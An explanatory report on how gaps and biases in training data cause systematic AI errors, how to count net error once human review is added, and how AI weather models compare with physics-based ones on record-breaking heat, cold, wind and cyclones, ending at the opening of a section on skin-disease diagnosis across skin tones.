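# Training-data bias, human correction and whether AI automation adds errors overall

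## How gaps in training data become errors, and how to count net error

Most AI systems in use today learn from examples. Developers collect past cases and their recorded answers, such as scans with their diagnoses or benefit claims with their outcomes, and adjust a mathematical model until its outputs match those answers. The model then tends to do well on new cases that resemble the old ones, and badly where the examples were few, missing or wrongly labelled. Training-data bias is any systematic difference between the examples and the cases the model will be used on. The term doesn't imply that anyone is prejudiced. In *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI ‘Bias’ for Legal Practice*, Emory and Grossman (2026) distinguish statistical bias, meaning error in the data or the model, from discriminatory bias, but add that statistical bias can produce discriminatory results.

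Organisations usually bring in AI for work that people were already doing imperfectly, so a list of an AI system's failures shows little by itself about whether AI adds errors overall. Net error measures this directly. It is the number of errors left at the end of a workflow with AI and its human checks, minus the number left when people did the work without AI. A negative figure means the total has fallen. Even then, there may be a large error shift, which is a change in which cases contain errors or which people are affected by them.

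### How a model is fitted

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Large models have billions of them. For each training example, a loss function measures how far the model's output is from the recorded answer. The training program computes the average loss over the examples, adjusts each parameter slightly to lower that average, and repeats this many thousands of times. Statisticians call this empirical risk minimisation. Every example has equal weight in the average, so each kind of case has weight in proportion to how often it appears.

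Take 10,000 training examples, of which 200 belong to an unusual kind. (An unusual case is one of a kind that is rare in the training data or absent from it.) Then

average error = 0.98 × error rate in common cases + 0.02 × error rate in unusual cases.

Suppose 2% of cases are unusual, and training has reached an error rate of 3% on common cases and 10% on unusual ones, for an average of 3.14%. A further adjustment would lower the common rate to 2% but raise the unusual rate to 40%. Training would make this adjustment because the average falls to 2.76%. With these shares, an improvement of one percentage point on common cases outweighs any increase of less than 49 points on unusual ones. The loss in a real system changes more smoothly than an error count, but it weights the cases the same way.

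Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *BRIDGE the Gap* how gaps in training data cause errors in the automated marking of school science answers. Each group contributes to the changes in a model's parameters in proportion to its share of the examples. High-scoring answers from pupils still learning English made up less than 1% of the data, so the model learned what a good answer looks like almost entirely from other pupils' prose, and it tended to mark the English learners too low. This can happen even when training works as intended. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) contains a proof that, once a model minimises average error, any alternative with different group error rates is worse for at least one group, so reducing errors for the rare group means increasing them for another.

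A very large model can avoid that trade-off during training because it has enough parameters to fit every example, including rare ones. The weakness then appears on new cases. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds on composite photographs in which waterbirds mostly appeared against water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land. The network classified every training picture correctly, but on new pictures it scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% in its worst group. A network can fit a few dozen pictures by memorising them, which doesn't help it classify new ones.

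The same researchers tried to fix this by training the model to minimise the worst group's error instead of the average error, with a strong penalty to discourage memorising. Worst-group accuracy rose to 84.6%, and average accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. But somebody had to think of the groups beforehand and label every training picture with its group.

### Four routes to systematic error

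An error is systematic if it recurs in the same kind of case, and random if it occurs in one case but not in the next one like it. Gaps in training data produce systematic errors in four ways, which can all be illustrated with an invented packing house. It sorts apples into sound and spoiled using a camera and a model trained on last season's photographs.

The arithmetic above describes how errors arise when a group is rare in the training data. Two in every hundred photographs showed russets, a variety with rough brown skin. Brown skin means rot on every other variety in the shed, so the model rejects sound russets.

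Some conditions are missing from the training data entirely. Suppose the training photographs come from last season, which had no late frost, and a late frost this season damages apples in a way that no photograph showed. The model still labels these apples "sound" or "spoiled", based on the closest familiar pattern, unless its builders gave it a way to abstain. Engineers call such an apple out-of-distribution, meaning outside the range or mix of situations that the training data covered.

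A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no lasting connection with it. Suppose workers photographed the spoiled apples in a back room under a yellow lamp. Yellow light then predicts spoilage perfectly and is easier to detect than a soft patch on the skin. A model that relies on the light works until someone changes the lamp. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions on that hospital's usual pneumonia rate.

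Finally, a model can learn errors from labels that are wrong in one direction. Bruises are hard to see on dark red apples, so last season's graders passed many bruised ones as sound, and the model trained on their labels repeats the mistake.

Labelling errors do more damage when they run in one direction than when they are random. If graders mislabelled one apple in ten at random, whether sound or spoiled, most labels for any given kind of apple would still be right, and the rule that best fit the data would still be the correct one. Emory and Grossman likewise observe that in messy data generally, errors that run in different directions tend to cancel. But if graders miss six in ten bruises on dark apples, most bruised dark apples are labelled "sound", and a model that fits the labels faithfully will be wrong about them nearly every time. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*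 (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier work in medical imaging to make the same contrast between random label noise, which models tolerate well, and systematic label bias, to which they are sensitive even at modest levels.

Asking more people to label each example is the usual remedy for unreliable labels, but it can make them worse. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When only one image in ten was cancerous, students missed 51% of the cancerous ones, and a majority vote of seven students missed more. This happens because voting strengthens whatever most people do, including their mistakes. If each labeller has a 40% chance of spotting a given cancerous cell, the chance that at least two out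 of three spot it is 0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6, or about 35%. In a second experiment, on a commercial labelling platform where a fifth of the images were cancerous, pooled yes-or-no labels missed 28% of the cancerous cells. Models trained on those labels inherited most of the error, missing 24%.

People who label rare things sometimes err towards "yes". Emory and Grossman describe junior lawyers who search batches of almost entirely irrelevant documents and keep marking a few as relevant, because finding none would feel like not doing the job. To tell which way labels are biased, one has to look at the particular labellers and their incentives.

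### What more data can repair

More data of the same kind helps with rare groups, but with diminishing returns. If 2% of a second season's photographs are also russets, the model has more russets to learn from, even though their share of the average stays the same. In one version of their method, Sagawa and colleagues assumed that the gap between training and test error in a group shrinks with the square root of the number of its examples. Under that assumption, halving the gap takes four times as many photographs.

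Adding more photographs from the same source does not close the other three routes to error. Photographs from a hundred frost-free seasons would still show no frost damage. More pictures from the back room would only strengthen the model's link between yellow light and spoilage, and more labels from the same graders would repeat the same oversight. Different data would help, such as photographs of apples from a frosty region, spoiled fruit under ordinary lamps, and dark apples that someone cut open to check.

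Geirhos and colleagues argued in 2020 that shortcuts survive even when datasets grow by orders of magnitude. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) qualifies this a little. It reports tests of 194 models that match images with text, using pictures of cars in which both the background and a nearby object suggested the wrong type of car. Accuracy in the worst group had practically no correlation with the number of parameters (0.05), but it did correlate with the size of the training set (0.41), presumably because larger web datasets include more unusual combinations of car and surroundings. Data selection also had a large effect. Models trained on a filtered collection of about two billion image-text pairs averaged 78.7% in the worst group, against 54.1% for an unfiltered collection of similar size. Those averages also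 reflect differences in model design, but comparisons that varied only the training data showed the same pattern.

People may also worry too much about groups that are rare in training data. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) took seven datasets covering areas such as income, credit and skin conditions, removed a disadvantaged group from the training data in steps, and tested on data that still included it. They measured how much less often the model recognised true positives in that group than in the advantaged one. Removing the group entirely widened this gap significantly in only two of eight comparisons. Flipping a fifth of the group's positive labels to negative had a larger effect, widening the gap between men and women from 1 point to 9 in chest X-rays and from 8 to 21 in income data. With labels that bad, the gap was smaller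 in six of the eight comparisons when the group was left out altogether, although most of those differences were within the spread between training runs.

These results fit the apple example. Leaving a group out of the training data does little harm if the same cues mean the same thing in that group. A model that has never seen a green apple can still spot rot on one if rot looks the same there as on the apples it was trained on. It makes errors on russets because their skin is naturally brown, and on other apples brown means rot. Having few examples of a group in the training data is a reason to look for errors, but it is a poor guide to how many there will be.

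### Why an ordinary test misses all four

Developers normally set aside a random part of their data, train the model on the rest, and report its accuracy on the part they set aside. This catches a model that has only memorised its examples, but it is a poor check on training-data bias because the test cases have the same gaps and biases as the training cases.

Even a high error rate in a rare group barely changes the overall rate. If a model gets 40% of cases wrong in a group that makes up 2% of the total, those errors add only 0.8 percentage points. Counting the group separately helps, but a test of 1,000 cases would include only 20 from that group, and eight errors in 20 are compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 19% to 64%. Conditions missing from the training data are also missing from the test. A shortcut works as well on the test photographs as on the training photographs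 because both sets came from the same back room. Wrong labels are worse still because they are also in the answer key, so a model that correctly spots a bruise on a dark apple is marked wrong.

Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, examined a popular collection for training fake-news detectors. All its genuine articles came from one news agency, and the fake ones came from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. After Verma removed the agency's name, the topic labels and the duplicates, a simple classifier still scored 0.98 (1 is perfect), apparently from house style alone. A more powerful language model scored 0.9995 on its validation data. On a separately built collection of true and false claims, the classifiers ranked claims barely better than chance, a weakness the validation score did not reveal. When Verma changed only the topics of the articles, the more powerful model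 lost more than twice as much of its ranking accuracy as the simple one.

### Counting what is left after review

A human check can remove some of these errors, and it can also add new ones. The catch rate is the share of the AI's errors that a reviewer corrects. A false correction is the replacement of a right AI answer with a wrong one. Divide the work into types of case, and for each type c write w(c) for its share of all cases, a(c) for the AI's error rate, k(c) for the catch rate, and f(c) for the share of right answers that reviewers spoil. The error rate after review is then

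E = Σ w(c) [ a(c)(1 − k(c)) + (1 − a(c)) f(c) ], summed over all types c.

The first term in the brackets is the AI errors that go uncorrected, and the second is the errors that reviewers introduce. Subtracting the error rate of people working without AI, weighted by the same shares, gives the net error rate.

An invented workload has 10,000 cases, 2% of them unusual. People working alone err in 5% of common cases and 10% of unusual ones. The AI errs in 2% of common cases and 40% of unusual ones, the rates from the training example above.

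| | Errors in 9,800 common cases | Errors in 200 unusual cases | Total errors | Harm, if an unusual error counts ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 490 | 20 | 510 | 690 |
| AI, no review | 196 | 80 | 276 | 996 |

Total errors fall by almost half, a net error of −234, but errors in unusual cases quadruple. Whether total harm also falls depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If an error in an unusual case does ten times the harm of an ordinary one, total harm rises from 690 to 996. The two workflows do equal harm when an error in an unusual case is 4.9 times as harmful as an ordinary one.

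The result also depends on the mix of cases staying the same. If a change in the weather or the clientele raised unusual cases from 2% to about 9% of the work, the AI would make as many errors as people do, even if the AI itself did not change. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) gives the general rule that the change in total error depends on how much the groups' shares change and how much their error rates differ. Here, the share of unusual cases rises by seven percentage points, and the AI's error rate is 38 points higher on those cases than on ordinary ones, so its total error rate rises by about 2.7 points.

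To bring harm back down to 690, reviewers must remove 306 of the 996 units. That means catching about 31% of errors, assuming they catch the same share in both kinds of case and make no false corrections. Both assumptions are doubtful. Reviewers who caught every error in common cases but none in unusual ones would still leave harm at 800. And if they changed just 1% of right answers to wrong ones, they would need to catch 42% of errors instead of 31%, because there are so many right answers.

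In general, review lowers the errors in a type of case only if a × k is greater than (1 − a) × f. In the common cases, where the AI is right 98% of the time, the false-correction rate has to stay below one forty-ninth of the catch rate, while in the unusual cases it can be up to two-thirds of it. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) derives a special case of this rule, in which the reviewer decides each case afresh. Handing over a set of cases then improves accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the model on that set. People in the example are less accurate than the AI on common cases, so having them decide every case again would restore the old 510 errors. If they decided only the 200 unusual cases, errors would fall to 196 + 20 = 216 and harm to 396, both lower than with people or AI alone.

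It is hard to judge a case afresh with the machine's answer on the screen. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), it leads people both to overlook problems that the system fails to flag and to act on wrong advice. In one experiment the report cites, with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when correcting it took extra effort. The catch rate therefore depends partly on working conditions. It may fall further when errors are rare. The reviewer in the example meets an error in fewer than 3 cases out of 100, and the students who sorted blood cells missed half of their targets when these appeared in 10 out of 100. The students' result is only an analogy; measured catch rates for AI errors come from experiments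 on reviewers themselves.

### What checking costs

Checking AI output takes time and money and causes delay, even when a check finds nothing, as nearly all do in the example. Spending two minutes on each of 10,000 cases takes 333 hours. Reviewers who catch 31% of errors correct about 85 in that time, or about one every four hours. The checks use up a fifth of the time the AI saved if people used to need ten minutes per case, and two-thirds if they needed three.

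Checking only the 200 unusual cases takes under seven hours. Reviewers would have to catch 38% of the errors in those cases to bring harm back to 690, spending about 13 minutes per error caught. These figures hold only if someone can tell which cases are unusual.

Selective review means sending only some AI outputs to a person, usually those in which the model reports low confidence. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) traces the idea to a rejection rule by the engineer Chow, and accounts for both the overhead of review and the reviewer's own error rate. *READY or Not* (2026) likewise evaluates the people and the AI as one system, and looks for the cheapest form of oversight that meets a set level of reliability.

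On familiar material, a model's confidence can be a good guide to which answers are wrong. A small language model in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) was wrong on 7.3% of 1,218 test prompts. Its error rate was 2.6% on the 80% of answers in which it was most confident. The other 20% contained 64 of the 89 errors, so a reviewer who checked only those answers would find an error in about one in four.

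Reviewers, however skilled, can't correct errors in outputs that aren't flagged for review. In *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026), a system for reading orthopaedic notes sent 27.7% of its outputs to review. About 861 errors went to reviewers, and 564 were in answers accepted without review. The paper assumes, without having measured it, that reviewers correct 70% of the errors they see. At that rate, they would correct 42% of all errors.

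A model's confidence is also least reliable in unusual cases, where the reviewer is most needed. A model that has learned a shortcut or was trained on biased labels can be confident and wrong. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) showed that letting a model abstain when unsure generally raises average accuracy but can widen the accuracy gap between groups, which goes unnoticed unless someone checks each group separately. Abstention still worked well for models that were equally accurate across groups before abstaining.

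Yu and colleagues used one model to predict whether the Columbia River at one station would be warm enough to harm salmon, and a second to estimate the risk that the prediction was wrong. They assumed that a missed warm day costs 100 times as much as a review, and a false alarm three times as much. Under those assumptions, calling a perfect reviewer is worthwhile when a "safe" prediction has more than a 1% chance of being wrong, or a "warm" prediction more than a 33% chance. Applying these thresholds requires reliable risk estimates, but at a new river the estimates can be too low. The researchers therefore added a rule that sends a case to review whenever its measurements are far from the training data. At ten other river stations, the rule flagged every day. Reviewing everything was the lowest-cost policy at eight of the ten, but only on the assumption that reviewers never made mistakes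 or ran out of time.

Real workplaces seldom have all the figures needed for this calculation. Net error in particular requires the error rate of people working without AI, and an organisation that did not measure it before adopting AI may be unable to recover it. The same four questions still apply to a weather service, a hospital or a welfare office. Where were the training data thin, or wrong in one direction? How did the total number of errors change once AI and its human checks were in place? Who is affected by the errors that remain? How much did the checking cost, including the checks that found nothing?

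## Weather forecasts of record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Weather services can compare error rates with and without AI more easily than most organisations can, because they learn within days whether a forecast was right and they keep their old forecasts. On ordinary weather, error rates are usually lower with AI. Researchers disagreed for much of 2026 about how well AI forecasts weather that breaks local records.

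### Two ways of making a forecast

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into boxes and solves equations for how air, heat and moisture move between them in short time steps. The best-known example is HRES, the high-resolution model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), with boxes about 9 km across. Its equations apply equally beyond past records, so if the conditions for 45°C are in place, the calculation gives 45°C even for a town that has never been that hot.

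Most AI weather models contain no physics equations. Developers train them on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, which combines old observations with a physics-based model to cover the whole globe. The training data usually start in 1979 and span about four decades. A typical training example pairs the state of the atmosphere at one moment with its state six hours later, so the model learns to forecast six hours ahead. To forecast five days ahead, the program runs the model twenty times, using each forecast as the input for the next.

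Four decades of global weather data include only about 40 Julys for any one town. If a July day is hotter than any in that record, the model has no local example to learn from. It can forecast that day only if what it learned from milder days, or from other places, still holds.

### Records in 2018 and 2020

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested this across the world's land outside Antarctica, which they divided into 244,450 grid cells. For each cell and calendar month, they found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind in ERA5 between 1979 and 2017. Any value in the test years that went beyond these counted as a record, so records could include unusually warm January days as well as July heatwaves.

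For 2020 they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Each record is one cell at one reading, so a heatwave that covers 500 cells at four successive readings counts as 2,000 records. Heat records still made up only about 0.09% of the year's readings, so errors on them hardly affect an overall score.

The researchers compared HRES with three AI models released around 2023: GraphCast from Google DeepMind, Pangu-Weather from Huawei, and FuXi from a team in Shanghai. They measured accuracy by root mean square error, the square root of the average squared error, which gives large errors more weight. Over all weather in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi were more accurate than HRES on temperature for most forecast lengths, and all three AI models were more accurate on wind. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES was more accurate at almost every forecast length, most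 clearly a few days ahead. The results for 2018 showed the same pattern.

The AI models' forecasts were generally too cool in record heat and too warm in record cold, and they predicted too few records overall. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts were loosely limited to the range of the training data. HRES had a much smaller bias. The three AI models also tended to make errors on the same events, possibly because they had all learned from the same data.

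Zhang and colleagues concluded that the AI models essentially interpolate between past weather patterns and have trouble going beyond them. But HRES and GraphCast differ in many ways besides their use of past data, so comparing the finished models can't establish what causes this trouble.

### Taking the strongest storms out of the training data

An earlier experiment did isolate the cause. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, used FourCastNet, an AI model that takes relatively little compute to train. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but absent from the historical record. The researchers created one by deleting part of the record.

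Stronger cyclones have lower air pressure at their centres. Sun and colleagues removed from the training data every moment when pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This excluded roughly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones and a quarter of the data. They trained one version of the model on the remaining data and, for comparison, one on all the data and one on data with a random quarter removed but every strong storm kept. They trained each version five times from different random starting points, then tested them all on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

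The version trained on all the data and the version trained with a random portion removed both forecast the storms' growth fairly well, though somewhat too weakly. The version trained without strong storms forecast pressures that barely went below 980 hPa, while Category 5 storms in this dataset are below 970 hPa. When a forecast began with a storm stronger than any in its training data, this version predicted that the storm would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, it forecast a Category 3 storm instead of a Category 5, and nothing in the output indicated a problem. Since randomly removing data did no harm, the cause must have been the missing storms, not the smaller amount of data.

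The versions forecast global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones about equally well, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have shown which versions could forecast a Category 5 storm.

Two more versions were each trained without strong storms from just one ocean. The model without strong storms from the western Pacific still forecast that storms there would intensify, and for 3 of the 13 it did about as well as the model with all the data. It had evidently learned from cyclones elsewhere. Storms outside the tropics can have equally low pressure, but they didn't help, although they were in every version's training data. They draw their energy from temperature contrasts, while tropical cyclones are driven by heat from condensing water vapour. So it seems to matter more whether the training data include the same kind of storm at a given pressure than whether they include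 that pressure at all. Zhang and colleagues mention a similar case, Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024, which GraphCast forecast well, perhaps because it resembled past extremes in other regions.

This is direct evidence that missing data can cause the failure, but only for one model and one kind of weather. Each of the 25 training runs took about a week on four graphics processors, and newer models take much more computing to train.

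### Why a good forecast can look too low

The replies to Zhang and colleagues began with the fact that the AI models tested, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, each forecast a single value. Training that penalises squared error pushes this value towards the average of the outcomes still possible, because the average has the smallest expected squared error.

Suppose that, given everything known on Wednesday, Friday afternoon's temperature is equally likely to be 36, 38, 40, 42 or 44°C. The ideal forecast of the average is 40°C, and over many such Fridays its errors cancel out. Suppose also that the old record is 41°C and the forecast is scored only on Fridays that broke it. Those days reached 42 or 44°C, an average of 43°C, so the forecast looks three degrees too low. If only days at least two degrees above the record count, just the 44°C days remain, and the same forecast looks four degrees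 too low.

This example has no ceiling, and the bias grows only because of how the days were chosen. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, prove the general result that, with the same information available, an ideal forecast of the average will always look too low on outcomes selected for being extreme, and a stricter threshold can never reduce the gap.

Selecting days this way also rewards exaggeration. Compare the honest forecast with one of 43°C every time:

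| Forecast for every such Friday | Root mean square error, all days | Root mean square error, record days only |
|---|---|---|
| 40°C | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 43°C | 4.1 | 1.0 |

The exaggerated forecast is worse overall but much better on the days that make the news. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) named this problem and explained that if people examine forecasts only after a catastrophe, "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy".

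Zhang and colleagues took three precautions against the dilemma. They reported errors for all weather alongside those for records. They counted false alarms as well as missed records, and HRES still did better than the AI models. Finally, they selected cases by forecast instead of outcome, using only those in which both HRES and a version of GraphCast adapted for operational use had predicted a record. HRES was more accurate on these too, although there were far fewer of them.

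Because of the dilemma, a bias that grows with the margin doesn't prove that there is a ceiling. But the dilemma doesn't explain why HRES did better. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, argue that the comparison was unfair because HRES is a single simulation, not an average, and so keeps its extremes. That can't be the whole explanation, because a simulation that picked one of the five Friday temperatures at random would also average 40°C on the record days, and its typical error would be larger than that of a constant 40°C forecast.

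### Which dataset counts as the truth

A better explanation is the data used to score the forecasts. Thermometers don't cover every grid cell, so researchers compare forecasts with a reconstruction of the weather. Zhang and colleagues followed a common convention and scored the AI models against ERA5, but HRES against ECMWF's operational analysis, the estimate of current weather from which each HRES forecast starts. This is meant to avoid penalising a model for differences between the two datasets.

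Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid and scored every model against both. These are the errors for heat records two days ahead, with ERA5 deciding in each case what counted as a record:

| Model | Error against ERA5 (°C) | Error against operational analysis (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 |
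| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 |

HRES outperforms the AI models by 0.87 to about 1.4 when each model is scored against its own dataset, as Zhang and colleagues found. All three AI models outperform HRES when every model is scored against ERA5, but HRES is ahead when every model is scored against the operational analysis. The ranking reverses in the same way for cold records. Zhang and colleagues also checked their result by scoring all models against a single dataset, and HRES stayed ahead, but that dataset was the operational analysis.

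The result for wind is more stable. For wind records that occurred, HRES had the smallest error with either dataset and at every forecast length tested. But when HRES and an AI model both predicted a wind record, the AI model's forecast was closer to ERA5.

The two datasets often disagree about whether a record occurred. For 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 cases of record heat in ERA5 and 795,818 in the operational analysis, but only 317,268 were in both. AI models also pick up the biases of the dataset they were trained on, so which model scores best depends partly on which dataset is used to check the forecasts.

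Statistical correction is another way to make the comparison fairer. In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) replaced each forecast value with a range of outcomes, based on what had happened when the same model gave similar values. If a model tends to forecast 40°C before days that reach 43°C, the correction accounts for this. After correction, GraphCast and FuXi gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings, including at record thresholds. However, the researchers fitted the correction to the same data they used for the test, so the result shows that the AI forecasts contain useful information about extremes, but not how well a weather service could use it to forecast future records.

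### Systems that forecast a range of outcomes

Most weather services run an ensemble, which is a set of simulations that differ slightly in their starting conditions or in the model itself, and use the spread to estimate probabilities. If 20 of 50 simulations break the record, the forecast probability of a record is 40%. Newer AI systems also produce ensembles, and two studies published in October 2026 compared them with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble.

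Both used scores that avoid the forecaster's dilemma because they count every day, with or without a record. The simplest is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened (1 for a record, 0 for none), so lower is better. In the Friday example, where the true chance of a record is 40%, a forecaster who always says 40% averages 0.24, while one who always says 100% averages 0.60. A related score adds up these squared differences over every temperature above the old record, so it also reflects how extreme the weather was.

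Wessel and colleagues tested two AI systems, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, on heat over land in 2022. Three days ahead, their Brier scores for record heat were 24% and 21% better than the physics-based ensemble's. Depending on the forecast length, 39–45% of the records were hotter than every simulation in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen. On 19 July 2022, the temperature in London was above all the physics-based simulations, even in the forecast made 12 hours earlier, while the AI systems had given a substantial probability to temperatures near the one that occurred.

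Two other results make the AI systems' advantage look smaller. When the researchers applied a standard statistical correction to the physics-based ensemble, it missed only 9–16% of records, about the same as the AI systems. The corrected ensemble did predict records too often, by a factor of about 1.4, and its Brier score was still worse than the AI systems' scores. When the researchers checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations, the AI systems' Brier scores were still 7–19% better, but about half of the station records were hotter than anything in the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based one.

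Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on record-breaking heat, cold and wind in 2022, using forecasts made two to ten days ahead. They set thresholds at the old record and at varying distances beyond it, measured in standard deviations of that month's extremes across years. Two days ahead, all four AI ensembles beat the physics-based ensemble at the record threshold, by 18–34% for heat and 34–41% for cold. At two standard deviations beyond the record, their advantage for heat grew to 55–62%. A ceiling on the values the AI models can predict would be expected to shrink that advantage.

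About 99% of the improvement in WeatherNext 2's score at the record threshold for heat came from days without a record. It gave fewer false alarms but hardly improved its forecasts of records that did occur. When the researchers scored its full range of forecast temperatures only on days with a record, it was 3% worse than the physics-based ensemble, and 18% worse on the most extreme records. Part of the growing advantage for heat also came from a weakness in the physics-based ensemble, which predicted the most extreme heat about eight times as often as it occurred in ERA5. The gain for extreme cold was more useful because all four AI systems reduced the error on records that occurred.

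Wessel and colleagues found that WeatherNext 2 was clearly better on actual heat records, but they scored it mainly against the operational analysis, which its developers had used to fine-tune it. Van Velthoven and colleagues used ERA5 for these figures. WeatherNext 2 is also better when scored against station data, but by a smaller margin.

The gains for wind were less reliable. Three of the four systems beat the physics-based ensemble at the record threshold for every forecast length, but GenCast-mini, a deliberately lightweight system, was 29% worse two days ahead. For the most extreme winds ten days ahead, WeatherNext 2 and another system, U-Cast, were about 5% worse than the ensemble. The evidence at these extremes is limited for all kinds of weather. Only 28 readings of heat, 203 of cold and 200 of wind in the year were two standard deviations past the record, and many probably came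 from the same few events.

Tropical cyclone forecasts show a similar split between a storm's path and its strength. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, on 41 storms from 2025. For about 90% of them, FGN gave the storm's true position a higher probability than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble did. But FGN underestimated the strongest winds, and ECMWF's ensemble was closer. Different training data may fix this. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a system trained on a database of past cyclones as well as on global weather. For storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of path, intensity and size gave an average of at least a day more warning than leading operational models.

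### Which claims survive

AI can forecast heat and cold beyond the local record. Several AI ensembles did so in 2022, and they outperformed the leading physics-based ensemble on most measures. This doesn't conflict with the cyclone experiment. A heat record for one grid cell in one month may be ordinary weather a few hundred kilometres away, so global training data probably include something like it. Sun and colleagues, however, removed strong tropical cyclones everywhere from the training data. The October studies don't test their finding that a model can fail badly on a kind of event missing from all of its data, so that finding still stands. Wessel and colleagues suggest similar removal experiments as a next step.

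Zhang and colleagues' practical warning about the older models also still partly holds. Anyone who prepares for the single temperature GraphCast forecasts will tend to be underprepared for a record, even if that value is a good average. Their ranking for temperature depends on the dataset, and their evidence for a ceiling is weaker than it first appeared. Their best-supported finding is that HRES had smaller errors on wind records that occurred.

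AI has reduced forecast errors for ordinary weather, and probably for record heat and cold too. For extreme wind, it may have shifted errors, making forecasts better on most days but worse in some of the most damaging storms. Its effect on heavy rain forecasts is still an open question. Zhang and colleagues left heavy rain out because ERA5's rainfall data are unreliable, and neither October study covers it.

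### Keeping the physics-based models running

The main check on AI forecasts is to keep running physics-based models beside them. Zhang and colleagues call for continued funding of both. In *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026), Erich Fischer, one of Zhang's co-authors, calls the findings a "warning shot" against replacing the older models too quickly. Leonardo Olivetti, a researcher not involved in the work, says in the same article that some major forecasting centres already use both kinds of model.

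A second AI model would be a weaker check than a physics-based forecast, since the AI models tended to go wrong on the same events. When the AI model has missed a storm, forecasters can see that the physics-based forecast disagrees with it. The cyclone experiment had no such visible disagreement.

Running a physics-based model to check AI forecasts is expensive. Martin Schultz, a computational scientist quoted by Tandon, refers to the "tremendous computational costs" of physics-based models but gives no figure. Sun and colleagues say that a trained AI model runs 10,000 to 100,000 times faster. If computing costs are roughly proportional to running time, adding AI forecasts to the existing system costs almost nothing, but keeping the physics-based model as a check gives up nearly all of the possible saving. Part of the cost would remain even without the check, because most AI models still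 need a physics-based system to turn observations into the starting conditions for each forecast.

Forecasters also need judgement when models disagree. In Van Velthoven and colleagues' comparison for 2020, HRES predicted 43% of ERA5's wind records two days ahead, and GraphCast predicted 22%. But only 25% of the wind records that HRES predicted occurred at the predicted place and hour, compared with 62% of GraphCast's. Forecasters who followed HRES whenever it showed a record would catch some of the storms that GraphCast missed, but they would also issue many more false alarms. Some of these would be near misses, where the record occurred in the next grid cell or a few hours later, so a warning for a whole region might still have been right.

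Weather services can also combine forecasts instead of choosing between them. Adding the specialised cyclone system to a weighted average of several models improved that average substantially. Meteorologists then adjust the result before it reaches the public. Wessel and colleagues didn't test that step. None of these studies measured how often forecasters correct an AI forecast that is too mild, how often they make a good one worse, or how much time they spend making adjustments.

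## Diagnosis of skin disease on light and dark skin

Unlike the weather studies, dermatology studies have recorded physicians' diagnoses before and after an AI system made a suggestion, and compared the results for light and dark skin. In the largest such experiment, AI reduced total errors, but it helped general practitioners less when the patient had dark skin.

The same disease can look different on light and dark skin. *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh, Badri and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Lyme disease, whose rash is typically a red or pink bull's-eye on light skin but may look brown, black or purple on dark skin. A model trained mostly on images of light skin can learn to rely on redness, a cue that fails on dark skin much as brownness failed for the russet apples.

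Researchers usually classify skin on the Fitzpatrick scale, from type I (lightest) to type VI (darkest). The scale describes how skin reacts to sunlight, so it is only a rough guide to colour.

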